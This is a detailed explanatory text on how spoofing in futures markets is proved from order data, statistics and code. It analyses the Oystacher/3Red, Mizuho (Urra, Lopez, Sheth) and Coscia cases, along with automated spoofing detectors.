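The investigator should also look for moments when an honest trader and a spoofer would act differently. One test is whether the large order stays when the small one does not fill. If it usually does, the fill probably matters to the decision to cancel, though that may be true of a market maker as well. A better test is whether the trader cancels the large order when the price moves towards it before the small one has traded, because a spoofer then has more reason to cancel than a bargain hunter. Even then, bad news may be driving the price down, so the investigator needs to check what else changed just before the cancellation.

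### How strong the inference is

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a trader is spoofing after someone observes a suspicious pattern. In terms of odds, it is:

odds of spoofing after seeing the pattern = odds before × (probability that a spoofer shows the pattern ÷ probability that an honest trader shows it)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the pattern is a fill rate below 5% on large orders, with cancellations that usually come within 0.2 seconds of an opposite-side fill. In this invented example, 80% of spoofers show the pattern, compared with 1% of honest account holders overall and 20% of honest fast market makers. The likelihood ratio is therefore 80 for account holders in general and 4 for fast market makers.

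| Honest comparison group | Probability of spoofing if 1 trader in 100 spoofs | Probability of spoofing if 1 trader in 10 spoofs |
|---|---|---|
| All account holders | 45% | 90% |
| Fast market makers | 4% | 31% |

Among 1,000 fast market makers, 10 spoof and 990 are honest. Eight of the spoofers and 198 of the honest traders show the pattern, so about 4% of the 206 who show it are spoofers. If the accused is a fast market maker, comparing her with all account holders instead would raise the probability that she is a spoofer from 4% to 45% without any new evidence about her.

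Nobody knows how common spoofing is, so the starting odds are partly a matter of judgment. Complaints from several firms may justify higher starting odds than a routine scan of every account would. Only the 90% figure in the table would meet the civil standard of more likely than not.

Combining several measures strengthens the case only as far as each adds new information. Three independent measures, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would give a combined ratio of 64. But an order cancelled after one second has had little time to fill, so a short life and a low fill rate are partly the same evidence. Similarly, 300 identical episodes make chance an unlikely explanation, but an honest program with a fixed repricing rule would also do the same thing 300 times.

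Selecting instances because they fit the pattern can make the evidence look far stronger than it is. Suppose an honest market maker's program places 10,000 pairs of small and large orders in a month. In 200 of them, the small order fills completely, and the program cancels the untouched large order within a second. An expert who studies only those 200 pairs will report fill rates of 100% and 0%. A spoofer's pairs, chosen the same way, would give the same rates, so the rates have a likelihood ratio of 1. The informative figure is the share of all pairs that fit, 2%, which the expert can compare with the share among similar traders.

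The eight invented orders show the same effect on a smaller scale. If the investigator drops the fourth pair because it does not meet his definition of an instance, the fill rate on large orders falls from 5% to 0% and the rate on small orders rises from 80% to 100%.

To avoid this, an investigator can choose the criteria using one set of data and test them on another, or select episodes by something unrelated to the outcome. The investigator in the Da Vinci case used the second method, selecting bursts of trading by the number of orders they contained.

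### Oystacher and 3Red

The CFTC sued Oystacher and 3Red in October 2015 over trading in copper, crude oil, natural gas, share-index and volatility futures. Oystacher traded by hand, with a mouse whose left button placed larger orders than its right. The CFTC alleged that he displayed large orders on one side, waited for others to join them, then cancelled and immediately traded against those who had joined, a reversal the parties called a flip. Unlike the trader in the invented example, he cancelled before the opposite-side order filled.

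His software included a wash blocker, a common tool that stops people from trading with themselves. When he entered a buy order at a price where he already had sell orders, the blocker automatically cancelled the sell orders, so he could cancel them and switch to buying with one click.

The *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), with which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ended the case, describes one instance in natural gas on 30 November 2012. Nine contracts were offered at the best price, $3.671. In about a third of a second, Oystacher added seven visible sell orders at that price, for 103 contracts. The bids at $3.670 disappeared and other traders began selling at that price. He then cancelled all seven orders, bid for 50 contracts at $3.671, and bought 43.

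The sell orders had a fill rate of 0% and lasted 0.39 to 0.73 seconds, while the buy orders had a fill rate of 86%. The size ratio was about 2, much lower than in the invented data. The trader benefited more in quantity than in price, since he bought 39 contracts at $3.671, where only nine had been on offer before he began.

The effect on book imbalance depends on how many price levels are counted. Across the three best prices on each side, imbalance moved from −0.01 to −0.29, a clear shift towards sellers, but across the five best it moved from −0.30 to −0.23, a slight shift towards buyers. The best offer had fallen by one step, so 135 contracts at $3.675 were no longer among the five best offers. An expert who calculated both measures after seeing the data could choose whichever suited the case.

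The CFTC's expert, the finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder, analysed 85,110 of Oystacher's orders over 62 trading days. He defined a flip as a cancellation followed within five milliseconds by an opposite-side order at the same or a better price. This gave 28,642 cancelled orders. He then kept only those that met four criteria:

- The order lasted less than a second.
- It at least doubled the quantity already waiting at the relevant prices.
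- It did not set a new best price.
- It was fully visible.

The resulting narrowed set contained 5,296 cancelled orders. The effect of the narrowing is visible in his figures for crude oil, which St. Eve reported:

| | Orders outside flips | All orders cancelled in flips | Narrowed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fill rate | 36.5% | 4.0% | Below 2% |
| Average time to cancellation | 3.74 seconds | 1.40 seconds | 0.54 seconds |
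| Share of orders that were icebergs | 13.6% | 5.8% | 0.6% |

In volatility futures, the average time to cancellation was 54 seconds for all flips but 0.66 seconds for the narrowed set, because Bessembinder had excluded every order that lasted longer than a second. The figures for all flips are therefore better evidence, but they also partly reflect how the orders were selected. An order that fills completely cannot be cancelled, so orders cancelled in flips will have a low fill rate whatever the trader intended.

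Bessembinder's best argument was that Oystacher's orders followed a pattern before the flips, which they should not have done if he had simply changed his mind in response to surprises. Five seconds before a flip in crude oil, he was adding about 17 contracts a second to the side he would cancel, and in the final second he was adding about 74. Over the same period, the share of icebergs among those orders fell from 56% to 2%. Icebergs made up 94% of the orders on the opposite side. The definition of a flip does not require this build-up of visible orders, though the one-second criterion for the narrowed set does favour late orders.

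Comparisons with other traders also pointed towards spoofing, but less consistently. In most of these markets, about 99% of accounts never flipped, but this is weak evidence because most accounts do not trade as he did. Comparing him with others who flipped is more useful. In crude oil, flips produced 45.5% of his executed trades, against 16% for the next highest trader. In share-index futures in June 2013, the figures were 33.2% and 27.9%, so at least one other trader relied on flips almost as much.

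### The defence's answer

Oystacher testified that he was willing to trade every order when he placed it. In a brief opposing the CFTC's request for an injunction, 3 Red Trading (2016) argued that each part of his trading was lawful and common. It cited CFTC staff research finding that traders in some markets cancelled just over half of their orders within half a second. In five of six markets, Oystacher cancelled a smaller percentage of his orders than other traders did on average. This is compatible with Bessembinder's findings because the defence counted all cancellations, while Bessembinder concentrated on flips.

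The defence also offered innocent reasons for the individual measures. The trader's cancelled orders had other people's orders ahead of them, so they were unlikely to fill quickly, while he priced the opposite-side orders to trade at once. He displayed orders in full when he wanted priority in the queue. He averaged 309 milliseconds on a reaction test, so he could have changed his mind within the 600 to 750 milliseconds that a typical cancelled order lasted. His reaction speed does not explain, however, why he would need to reverse his view so often just after building a large visible position.

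The objection to the selection criteria was stronger. According to 3 Red Trading, the CFTC's enforcement staff chose the final criteria after Bessembinder had begun examining Oystacher's data, and based them on patterns in that data. Bessembinder replied that there was no selection bias as long as nobody used the narrowed set to describe other trading. This answers the complaint about generalising from the set, but short cancellation times within the set are still uninformative if the criteria required them.

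Bessembinder came closer to a fresh test when he examined Treasury futures on two days in February 2016, after the CFTC had sued. Only two of 53 flips met his criteria, and the build-up in the final second had disappeared. He then looked at the 30 seconds before each flip in five-second blocks, and found that Oystacher was still adding more visible orders to the side he would cancel. He concluded that Oystacher had kept the strategy but slowed it down. This is plausible, because by then 3Red had introduced controls that limited the size and speed of his orders. But Bessembinder changed the test after the first version failed, so the result is weaker evidence than if the original test had succeeded.

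Daniel Fischel, the defence's expert, objected that averages over thousands of flips cannot establish what happened in each one. Bessembinder accepted this but considered the overall pattern relevant to the likelihood that any one flip involved spoofing. Both points are sound, so statistics support a finding about the trader's general practice better than one about each of the 5,207 orders in the CFTC's complaint.

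St. Eve found Bessembinder persuasive and noted that Fischel had often considered the factors separately, ignoring their combined effect. She still refused the injunction in July 2016, because the trial was about six months away and 3Red's new controls, which she ordered it to keep, made further violations unlikely. One control capped the quantity Oystacher could display at any price, and another imposed a one-second delay between cancelling an order and placing one on the opposite side.

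In August she rejected the defendants' argument that the spoofing ban was too vague. According to Clifford Chance's *US court determines that circumstantial evidence can prove manual spoofing* (2016), she also held that the CFTC could rely on trading patterns, market conditions and examples instead of alleging direct evidence of intent. The defendants settled in December without admitting or denying the findings. They agreed to pay $2.5 million and accept an independent monitor for three years, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2016). The case established that order-flow evidence can support a claim of spoofing by a manual trader, but no jury decided whether this evidence proved the claim.

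### Detectors on real market data

Some of the evidence against Oystacher began with programs his competitors had written. Citadel's "Pull-Swipe Detector" searched the anonymous public feed for moments when more than half of the displayed quantity on one side vanished just before a trade of at least 200 contracts on the other. The CFTC traced the trades in Citadel's complaint to Oystacher. CGT Analytics, another trading firm, built a similar detector and filed its own complaints. 3 Red Trading pointed out that both firms had also complained about orders the CFTC did not allege were spoofs, which suggests the programs produced false alarms. St. Eve's opinion gives no error rate for either program.

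Fabre and Challet reached their estimate that 31% of large cryptocurrency orders could have spoofed the market by working from the spoofer's likely profit. They trained a neural network on one million orders from the exchange Coinbase to predict how the price would move over the next second, and used another million to validate it. For each new order, they then calculated:

expected gain from spoofing = expected cost of a small trade without the large order − expected cost with it

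The second cost includes the risk that the large order fills and the trader has to unwind it at a loss. The program flagged an order whenever the expected gain was positive. Of 88.3 million bitcoin orders, 8.6 million met the $4,500 threshold for a large order, and the program flagged about 2.7 million of those.

The flagged large orders averaged $25,291, compared with $15,980 for the others, and were placed further from the best price. In the following second, the price moved an average of 0.15 hundredths of a percent in the direction that would help a spoofer, compared with 0.05 for the others. Fabre and Challet treat these differences as validating their method. However, the calculation used size and distance as inputs, so flagged orders would be expected to differ in both. An honest large order can also move the price.

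The data contained no trader identities, so Fabre and Challet could not check whether the person who placed a flagged order had anything to gain on the other side. They assumed a small opposite-side order of $100. They also had no known cases of spoofing, so they could not calculate an error rate, but the number of flags limits how accurate the program could be. If one large order in 100 was a spoof and the program caught every one, 30 of every 31 flagged orders would not be spoofs.

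Prosecuted cases can be used to measure a detector's errors, because a court or regulator has already identified some of the spoof orders. Fabre and Challet cite Do and Putniņš's *Detecting layering and spoofing in markets* (2023) as an example of this approach. These cases are a selected sample, because regulators prosecute the spoofers they can find. A detector may therefore perform well on them and still miss people who trade differently. Some of the remaining orders may also be spoofs that nobody caught, and a detector that correctly flags one of them will appear to have made a mistake.

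## Proof from trading data alone: the Mizuho bond futures case

Oystacher's case settled, but in *Jorge Lopez Gonzalez, Poojan Sheth, Diego Urra v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), the UK's Upper Tribunal decided whether order-flow evidence proved what three bond traders intended. The traders placed all their orders by hand, not through an algorithm. The case still matters because the tribunal found that they had deliberately manipulated the market, although no message or witness revealed that intention. Clifford Chance's *Upper Tribunal decision in Urra, Lopez & Sheth v FCA* (2025) describes it as a rare example of the tribunal examining spoofing allegations in detail.

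### The orders and how they came to light

Diego Urra ran the European government bond desk at Mizuho International, a bank in London. Jorge Lopez Gonzalez (whom the tribunal calls Lopez) and Poojan Sheth, a junior trader, sat on either side of him. The desk quoted prices to clients for Italian government bonds and hedged its positions with Italian bond futures on Eurex, a German exchange. If the desk bought €10 million of bonds from a client, it might sell futures to protect itself against a fall in bond prices.

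In July 2016 Eurex asked about two episodes on 29 June. In one, Sheth placed three bids for 500 contracts each and Lopez bid for 200, while Lopez was also offering to sell 25. The 25 sold, and the traders cancelled all four bids. Mizuho's compliance department told the desk to stop placing large futures orders away from the best bid or offer price, and the pattern ended immediately. The department reviewed a sample of days and called its conclusion "indeterminate". Mizuho gave Urra a final warning for poor supervision and Sheth a first warning for poor order handling, but took no action against Lopez.

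The FCA later examined all the traders' futures orders from June and July 2016 and identified 233 instances containing 341 suspect orders. Sheth had placed 151 of these, Urra 135 and Lopez 55. An instance had to meet these criteria:

- One of the traders placed an order for at least 200 or 250 contracts, depending on who was involved, and displayed its full size.
- One of them had an order on the opposite side at the same time that was smaller, or looked smaller because it was an iceberg.
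- The large order disappeared shortly after the small one had traded fully or mostly.

The FCA also relied on other features of these instances. Nearly all the suspect orders were close enough to the touch for others to notice, but too far away to be likely to trade. Many were the same size. Urra, for example, repeatedly placed orders for 444 contracts. The traders could also have combined their orders. A trader who wanted to buy 10 contracts and sell 500 could have offered 490, which would have cost less.

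The traders accepted that the record of their orders was accurate. The tribunal used these instances, among others, to illustrate the pattern:

| Trader | Suspect order nearest the touch | Small order beforehand | Time from suspect order to next fill of small order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urra | 444 contracts | Partly filled, then stalled for over 10 seconds | Within 0.2 seconds |
| Urra | 444 contracts | Unfilled for over 9 seconds | Within 0.3 seconds |
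| Urra | 444 contracts | Partly filled, then stalled for over 7 seconds | Within 0.1 seconds |
| Lopez | 200 contracts | Unfilled for over 28 seconds | Within 0.7 seconds |
| Lopez | 200 contracts | Unfilled for over 12 seconds | Within 0.2 seconds |
| Sheth | The last of three large orders | Unfilled for over 86 seconds | Within 0.2 seconds |

In all six, the trader cancelled the suspect order nearest the touch within four seconds of the small order filling. These are clear examples, but in 22% of the 233 instances, the small order had begun to fill before the suspect order arrived.

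The FCA searched calls, emails and messages from around the time of some of the instances and found no discussion of why the traders were placing the large orders. A technical fault had left most of Sheth's calls unrecorded, so the search was incomplete. The three traders also sat side by side, so they had little need to write or phone each other. Two colleagues who could overhear them told the FCA they had heard nothing suspicious.

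### How Mizuho compared with other firms

The FCA compared Mizuho's orders with those of every other firm in the same futures market. The Upper Tribunal adopted the following figures as findings of fact. In these figures, a large order is one for at least 200 contracts.

| Measure | Mizuho | All other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders placed | 466 | 2,406 |
| Large orders cancelled without any fill | 98.5% | 27.72% |
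| Contracts in large orders that traded | 0.44% | 20.7% |
| Large orders placed at the best price or better | 1.93% | 80.34% |
| Contracts in small orders that traded | 66.98% | 16.58% |

These figures include 124 large orders that the three traders placed outside the 233 instances. The FCA therefore could not have created the difference by choosing which instances to count. Mizuho was also unusually successful with its small orders, so a general difficulty in trading does not explain its low fill rate on large ones.

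These percentages are not fully independent evidence, however, because Mizuho's low fill rate partly reflects its pricing. The other firms' fill rates also varied widely around their average. Flow Traders, a specialist in algorithmic and high-frequency trading, placed 352 large orders and none of them traded. A fill rate of zero can therefore have an innocent cause, unless Flow Traders was also spoofing, which these figures cannot show. Crédit Agricole traded only 4.56% of the contracts in its 580 large orders. The tribunal wrote that Mizuho had placed the most large orders, but according to the tribunal's own table, Mizuho ranked first only by number of contracts.

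The FCA said in its pleadings that 95% of the contracts in the small orders had traded before the traders cancelled the suspect orders. This figure is not among the findings, and it had to be high because the FCA had counted an instance only if the small order had fully or mostly traded.

### The likely effect on other traders

Before considering intent, the tribunal asked how the suspect orders would have looked to the rest of the market. Stephen Creaturo, the FCA's expert, had run a government bond desk at Nomura. He said that traders watch for a surplus of orders on one side of the book, and that even a small one can cause algorithms to buy or sell. Andrew Kasapis, the traders' expert, had experience analysing trading data but had never traded bonds. He argued that the market could easily absorb orders of this size, so they would not have influenced anyone.

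Kasapis had overstated how much trading took place while the suspect orders were in the book. For each order, he counted all the trades in the clock minutes in which it began and ended, even if it had lasted only a few seconds. In one instance he counted 204 contracts, but 194 of them had traded when the order was not in the book.

Only 0.02% of all orders in this market were for 200 contracts or more. When Sheth bid for 400 contracts on 23 June, other traders were displaying fewer than 100 at every price. The tribunal concluded that the suspect orders were likely to suggest a large change in supply or demand, and that the price would most probably move towards the small order. It accepted that a trader placing them would have known this. The FCA did not have to prove that the price had moved.

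Honest large orders have the same effect, so this conclusion did not settle what the traders intended. The FCA's criteria did not settle it either, because the FCA had used them to select the instances. Sheth's lawyer compared this to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. The tribunal thought the pattern could support an inference of spoofing, but accepted that it might also be consistent with the strategies the traders described. It therefore examined whether those strategies made sense and whether the traders had behaved as if they were following them.

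### Urra and Sheth: information discovery

Urra and Sheth said they were testing whether clients split their orders. A client with €50 million of bonds to sell might sell €10 million to Mizuho and the rest to another bank, without telling either about the other. The other bank would hurry to hedge by selling futures. A visible bid for 450 contracts, slightly below the market price, might tempt it to sell them all at once. Mizuho would then have bought futures cheaply and learned that its client had split the order.

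This explanation accounts for most of the FCA's criteria. The order had to be large and fully visible to attract the other bank, and below the market price to be profitable. It would often overlap with a small order on the opposite side, because Mizuho would be hedging its own trade with the same client. If nobody responded, there was no reason to leave the large order in the book. The tribunal also accepted that an order Urra placed for 450 contracts in May 2016 had filled, and that he had told Sheth about it.

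The order sizes did not fit this explanation. Orders for 400 to 500 contracts represent about €40–50 million of ten-year bonds, but the client trades that Urra and Sheth suggested as likely triggers ranged from about €0.5 million to €10 million. The tribunal accepted Creaturo's evidence that clients seldom split large orders, and that those who did typically divided them fairly evenly among no more than three banks. Sheth linked one order for 500 contracts to a client's request to trade €1.3 million of bonds, a trade Mizuho could have hedged with about two contracts.

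It also made little sense to wait for a seller to come down to a large visible bid, because such bids tend to push the price up, away from the bid. Mizuho would have learned little about its client either way. Trading on Eurex is anonymous, so a fill would not have identified the seller. If nobody sold, the other bank might have hedged at a better price or not at all.

Neither trader kept a record of which clients he had tested or what he had learned, which is odd for a strategy meant to gather information. Linklaters' *Upper Tribunal turns trader in its latest landmark spoofing case* suggests the decision has implications for how individual traders document their strategies. Urra placed one suspect order at 18:12, when the bond market had been closed for 42 minutes and only 17 futures contracts had traded in the previous five minutes. He was unlikely to find another bank urgently hedging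 a €45 million bond trade at that hour.

The tribunal did not accept all of the FCA's criticisms. The FCA said it was pointless to test a client that had taken its business elsewhere, but the tribunal thought such a client was just as likely as any other to be splitting its orders. Urra and Sheth argued that they had used the strategy less in July because it was not working, whereas successful spoofers would have carried on. The number of instances did fall from 179 in June to 54 in July, but total trading in the futures also fell by more than half. The tribunal treated this evidence as neutral.

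A trader can sincerely follow a poor strategy, and the tribunal acknowledged that implausibility and lack of success were not necessarily decisive. This mattered most for Sheth, whose lawyer argued that a junior trader copying his manager had not been dishonest. But Sheth's choices did not fit the strategy well. For one of the episodes that Eurex had queried, he said his trigger was a bond purchase Lopez had made on an electronic exchange. That purchase involved no client, so there was no client order to split.

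### Lopez: anticipatory hedging

Lopez said he was preparing for requests from clients to trade €20–30 million of bonds, a kind of business that Mizuho rarely won. If he expected a client to buy bonds, he could first buy futures at a good price and then offer the client a better deal. He said his small orders had nothing to do with this, and that some were bound to overlap with his large ones because he had placed 1,139 small orders in two months.

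He produced a list of 93 client requests that would have required a hedge of at least 200 contracts. Banca d'Italia had sent 47 of them, all to buy bonds from Mizuho. The tribunal accepted that these requests were predictable in size, direction and bond type, but not in timing. They generally arrived between 11:00 and 13:00, and on some days there were none.

A position of 200 contracts would have exposed Lopez to price changes while he waited and made it harder to offer good prices to clients trading in the other direction. The tribunal thought taking this risk for a narrow set of requests would be irrational for a market maker. It would also have been out of character, since Lopez managed his risk so closely that 103 of his small orders were for a single contract. He once bid for one contract while offering 200.

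The number of overlaps is also hard to reconcile with his account. The tribunal's figures show that he placed 88 large orders, including those outside the 233 instances. All but five overlapped at some point with a small order on the opposite side from one of the three traders. This would be very unlikely if the orders were unrelated, unless the desk had small orders in the book for most of the day.

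### What the traders did with their large orders

Creaturo thought the short delay between a small order filling and a suspect order being cancelled was particularly powerful evidence. The tribunal agreed that the coincidence was striking. It found that this delay varied much less than the time the suspect orders spent in the book, which suggests that the fills prompted the cancellations.

Urra's figures support this less clearly than the tribunal suggested. In the ten instances it examined that involved only him, he generally cancelled the large order 1.3 to 4.6 seconds after the small order filled. Apart from one that lasted 46 seconds, these large orders lasted 1.9 to 4.8 seconds in total, which is just as narrow a range. When a small order fills almost as soon as the large one arrives, the timing doesn't show whether the trader reacted to the fill or simply waited a few seconds. The FCA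 had also required a prompt cancellation when it selected the instances, including the others in which the tribunal said it saw the same pattern.

Urra and Sheth argued that a single market movement could explain both the small order trading and the large one being cancelled. If the price rose, a small offer would sell and a large bid below it would become less likely to trade, so a trader might reasonably cancel the bid. This could explain any one cancellation, but it does not easily explain a repeated pattern. On 20 June, Sheth offered 500 contracts at €140.86 and cancelled the offer three times within 40 seconds. Lopez had small bids on the opposite side, and the timing of Sheth's orders appeared to follow them. The tribunal found it difficult to conceive of a legitimate strategy that would produce this.

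The traders also changed direction quickly. Sheth once bid for 1,000 contracts in two orders while selling 17. Within 25 seconds he was offering to sell 1,000 while buying 17. If his explanation were true, he would have had to believe there was a hidden seller and then, seconds later, a hidden buyer.

The best evidence of Sheth's and Lopez's intent is probably how they reacted when their large orders were about to trade. On one occasion, the price jumped to the level where Sheth was offering 500 contracts and Lopez 200. Both cancelled those orders within 0.2 seconds of each other, even though Lopez's small order had not yet filled. An honest seller should have welcomed the chance to trade. The near-simultaneous cancellations do not show that the two were working together, because both may have been reacting to the same jump.

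Urra's suspect orders began to trade three times:

| Size of order | Contracts traded | His reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 444 | 3 | Moved the order away from the touch after 0.5 seconds |
| 500 | 39 | Cancelled after 0.9 seconds |
| 444 | 42 | Cancelled after 2.1 seconds |

Urra's lawyer suggested that he wanted one large counterparty and withdrew his orders because they were filling in small pieces. The tribunal found this difficult to accept, because Urra could not see who was trading with him. A large counterparty might well have filled most of its order at better prices before reaching his.

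### The strongest points for the traders

Thirty-four of the traders' 465 large orders had no small order on the opposite side at any time. The tribunal found nothing else to distinguish them from the suspect orders. A spoofer would have no reason to place such an order unless he intended to add a small one and then changed his mind, so these orders are real evidence for the traders. Creaturo called them outliers, and the tribunal did not think he had to explain every aspect of the trading. They make up only 7% of the total. The traders cancelled large orders without a fill whether or not there was a small order opposite. In six instances they also changed the price of a large order after the small one had filled, when a spoofer would have had no obvious reason to keep the large order.

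The potential savings were small. The gap between the best bid and the best offer was usually one price step, worth €10 per contract. Lopez once had five contracts to sell, so selling immediately would have cost him about €50. If someone had accepted his bid for 200 contracts, each step down in the price would have cost him €2,000. The traders asked why they would risk their careers for so little, and pointed out that the FCA had made no case on motive. But the desk usually earned less than one price step on a bond trade, so saving a step on the hedge could noticeably increase its profit. Profit was also the largest factor in Urra's and Lopez's appraisals. A motive is therefore possible, but it is not a strong part of the case.

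The traders also argued that conspirators would have agreed on a single explanation instead of offering two. Collaboration matters because 114 of the 233 instances involved orders from more than one of them. A trader could deliberately help a colleague's small order only if he knew about it. Their screens did not show whose orders were whose, so they would have had to tell each other. The FCA replied that the traders claimed to have used different strategies without collaborating, yet had produced an identical pattern. The FCA's argument seems better, since people who invent excuses separately may well invent different ones, and Mizuho did not interview Lopez until several weeks after the others. *Tribunal upholds spoofing decision despite no 'smoking gun'*, an article on the news site Risk.net, notes that the FCA succeeded without direct evidence of collusion.

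The hearing took place in early 2025, more than eight years after the trading, and much of the evidence was missing. The tribunal accepted an estimate that clients had sent the desk about 2,500 requests by telephone or chat, for which the traders had no records. The traders also had no record of bond market prices or their own live positions from the time. The tribunal found that some of the FCA's delays were unexplained, including five months between receiving Mizuho's internal report and appointing investigators. It agreed that nobody could fairly criticise the traders for forgetting individual orders.

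However, it would not assume that the missing records would have helped the traders. Earlier action might not have made much difference to their memories. In October 2016 Lopez attributed one of his June orders to a client request that arrived after he had placed the order. The lost records might well have explained particular cancellations, but they are less likely to have explained why the traders repeatedly withdrew orders that were about to trade, or why Sheth made the same offer three times in 40 seconds.

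### Knowledge, dishonesty and penalties

All three traders had completed a Mizuho training course with an example very close to what the FCA accused them of. In the example, a trader who wants to sell 3,000 shares places an order to buy 100,000, sells his shares when the price rises, and deletes the buy order. The course identified this as spoofing. The tribunal found that the traders understood what spoofing was and knew that placing orders without intending to trade them was market abuse.

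The closest thing to an admission is a compliance officer's note of an interview with Sheth in August 2016. According to the note, he said large orders on the opposite side often helped the desk's small orders trade. He may have been describing an effect rather than a purpose, and he also said the large orders provided information about the market. The tribunal doubted that the interview notes were accurate, partly because one recorded Lopez explaining multiple orders he had never placed.

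The traders' later behaviour hurt their credibility. All three insisted that Eurex had asked only about Sheth's habit of placing several large orders at once, but its letter had plainly also asked why the desk placed large bids while selling and then deleted them. The tribunal found their refusal to acknowledge this "difficult to understand". It also noted that none had sought the approval Mizuho required for new trading strategies.

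The tribunal found all three traders dishonest and upheld the FCA's decision to ban them from regulated financial work. It reduced Urra's penalty from £395,500 to £223,400 and Sheth's from £100,000 to £57,600, and left Lopez's at £100,000. Mizuho had already withheld their proposed bonuses for 2016–17 of £400,000 for Urra, £100,000 for Sheth and £50,000 for Lopez.

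## Proof from code, instructions and programmers

The Mizuho traders placed their orders by hand and left no written account of why, so the tribunal had to infer their purpose from the orders. Someone who wants software to spoof has to decide in advance when it will cancel its orders, and usually has to explain this to a programmer. The resulting code, notes and emails can show what that person wanted before the first order reached the exchange. Prosecutors used such evidence to win the first US criminal trial for spoofing, against the New Jersey trader Michael Coscia. They later failed to convict a programmer who had written software for a different spoofer.

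### What Coscia's programs did

Coscia owned a small firm, Panther Energy Trading, and had about 25 years' experience in the markets. In 2011 he had a programmer, Jeremiah Park, build two programs. Flash Trader placed small orders, and Quote Trader placed large ones on the opposite side of the order book. Coscia used them for about ten weeks, from August to October, on the Chicago exchanges owned by CME Group and on ICE Futures Europe in London.

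The FCA's *Final Notice* (2013) on Coscia's London trading describes the sequence in detail. The software waited until the best prices had held still for a minimum time, the spread was wide enough, and the quantity at the touch was within set limits. It then placed a small order, typically for 10 to 20 contracts, at around the best price. Several orders for more than 50 contracts followed on the other side, each priced closer to the small order than the last. In one example in Brent crude oil futures, the software bought 17 contracts and sold them again:

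| Milliseconds from start | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Bid for 17 at $115.86 |
| 23 | Offer 122 at $115.89 |
| 122 | Offer 85 at $115.88 |
| 231 | Offer 54 at $115.87 |
| 232–234 | The bid for 17 fills |
| 257–265 | Cancel all three large offers |
| 294 | Offer 17 at $115.88 |
| 316 | Bid for 99 at $115.82 |
| 423 | Bid for 88 at $115.83 |
| 550 | Bid for 122 at $115.86 |
| 579 | The offer of 17 fills |
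| 593–609 | Cancel all three large bids |

Each contract covers 1,000 barrels, so a gain of two cents a barrel on 17 contracts made $340 in about six-tenths of a second. On some days Coscia's software repeated the pattern hundreds of times.

Most of the suspect orders described so far were placed away from the best price, but Coscia's were not always. His offer of 54 at $115.87 was lower than everyone else's, so any buyer would have reached it first, and an investigator who looked only for large orders away from the best price would have missed it. Coscia relied on speed to avoid being filled, and that offer was in the book for 34 milliseconds.

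He also relied on three rules in the code. The software cancelled the large orders when any of these things happened:

1. A set time passed, usually measured in milliseconds.
2. Another trader filled part of a large order.
3. The small order filled completely.

The software had different rules for partly filled sell orders and buy orders. If someone bought 5 of the 54 contracts on offer, the software withdrew the other 49 and the rest of the large offers. If someone sold it 3 of the 17 contracts it was bidding for, it kept bidding for the other 14. In practice, a large order could fill completely only if other traders took all of it before the software could react.

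### The instructions and the trial

A grand jury indicted Coscia in October 2014 on six counts of spoofing and six of commodities fraud. The charges concerned six instances with a combined profit of only $1,070. Jones Day's *Spotlight on Spoofing* (2016) suggests that prosecutors cared less about the amount than about how easily he could repeat the trades. Over ten weeks, he placed more than 450,000 large orders and made about $1.4 million.

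Coscia's trial began in October 2015 and lasted seven days. Barnes & Thornburg's *Update from the Coscia Trial* lists the evidence of intent that the prosecutor promised in his opening statement, including Park's testimony, emails between Park and Coscia, and handwritten notes Park made while Coscia explained what he wanted. Park testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy" and be "used to pump" the market, according to *United States of America v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), the appeals court opinion upholding the conviction. Park took this to mean getting a reaction from other traders' algorithms. He also said that the large orders were designed to avoid being filled.

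This is unusually good evidence because it explains both the size of the orders and the reason for cancelling them. An honest market maker might also tell a programmer to cancel large bids quickly, but would have some reason for wanting to buy at that price, whereas a trader placing decoy bids doesn't need one. The jury had to rely on Park for Coscia's words, but Park wrote his notes at the time, so he is unlikely to have reinterpreted the conversations after the authorities became interested.

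The trading record agreed with Park's description:

| Market and measure | Small orders | Large orders |
|---|---|---|
| CME exchanges, orders filled | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| ICE, orders traded | About 52% | 0.5% |
| Brent on ICE, orders filled completely | 44.5% | 0.1% |
| Brent on ICE, orders filled at least partly | 63% | 3.5% |

The last two rows come from the FCA and the others from the trial. Coscia's lawyer told the jury that large orders had filled in full or in part more than 8,000 times. That is less than 2% of the large orders but over 20 times what a fill rate of 0.08% would produce, so the 0.08% probably counts only complete fills. Coscia's small orders were more likely to trade than his large ones on all of these measures, and 18 times as likely on the measure most favourable to him.

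The prosecution also compared Coscia with other traders. John Redman, ICE's director of compliance, testified that traders usually place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Hendrik Bessembinder, who was also the CFTC's expert against Oystacher, found that Coscia had cancelled just over 97% of his large orders within a second, while other high-frequency firms cancelled just under 35% of theirs that quickly.

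Before he was charged, Coscia told the CFTC he had noticed, from years of watching the screen, that more trading took place when one side of the market was larger than the other, and had built a program to make the market lopsided. When the CFTC's lawyers asked why the program cancelled large orders at risk of filling but not small ones, he said, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he added that cancelling the large orders reduced his risk, which he had thought was common sense. He also said he had no preference about which side filled. His lawyers argued that every order was real because anyone could have traded with it.

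The trader's account of lopsided markets helped the prosecution by showing that he had chosen the large orders for their effect on other people, though someone can want that effect and still be willing to trade. The claim of indifference is much harder to believe, because an indifferent trader would have no reason to treat a partial fill on one side as an emergency and ignore it on the other. As Bessembinder noted, more than ten times as many contracts traded through the small orders as through the large ones. A large fill is indeed riskier than a small one, but a trader who did not want to risk owning 122 contracts could have bid for fewer.

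The jury took about an hour to convict Coscia on all twelve counts. In July 2016 Judge Harry Leinenweber sentenced him to 36 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The U.S. Department of Justice's *High-Frequency Trader Sentenced to Three Years in Prison for Disrupting Futures Market* (2016) called the case the first federal prosecution of its kind. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld the conviction and sentence in August 2017.

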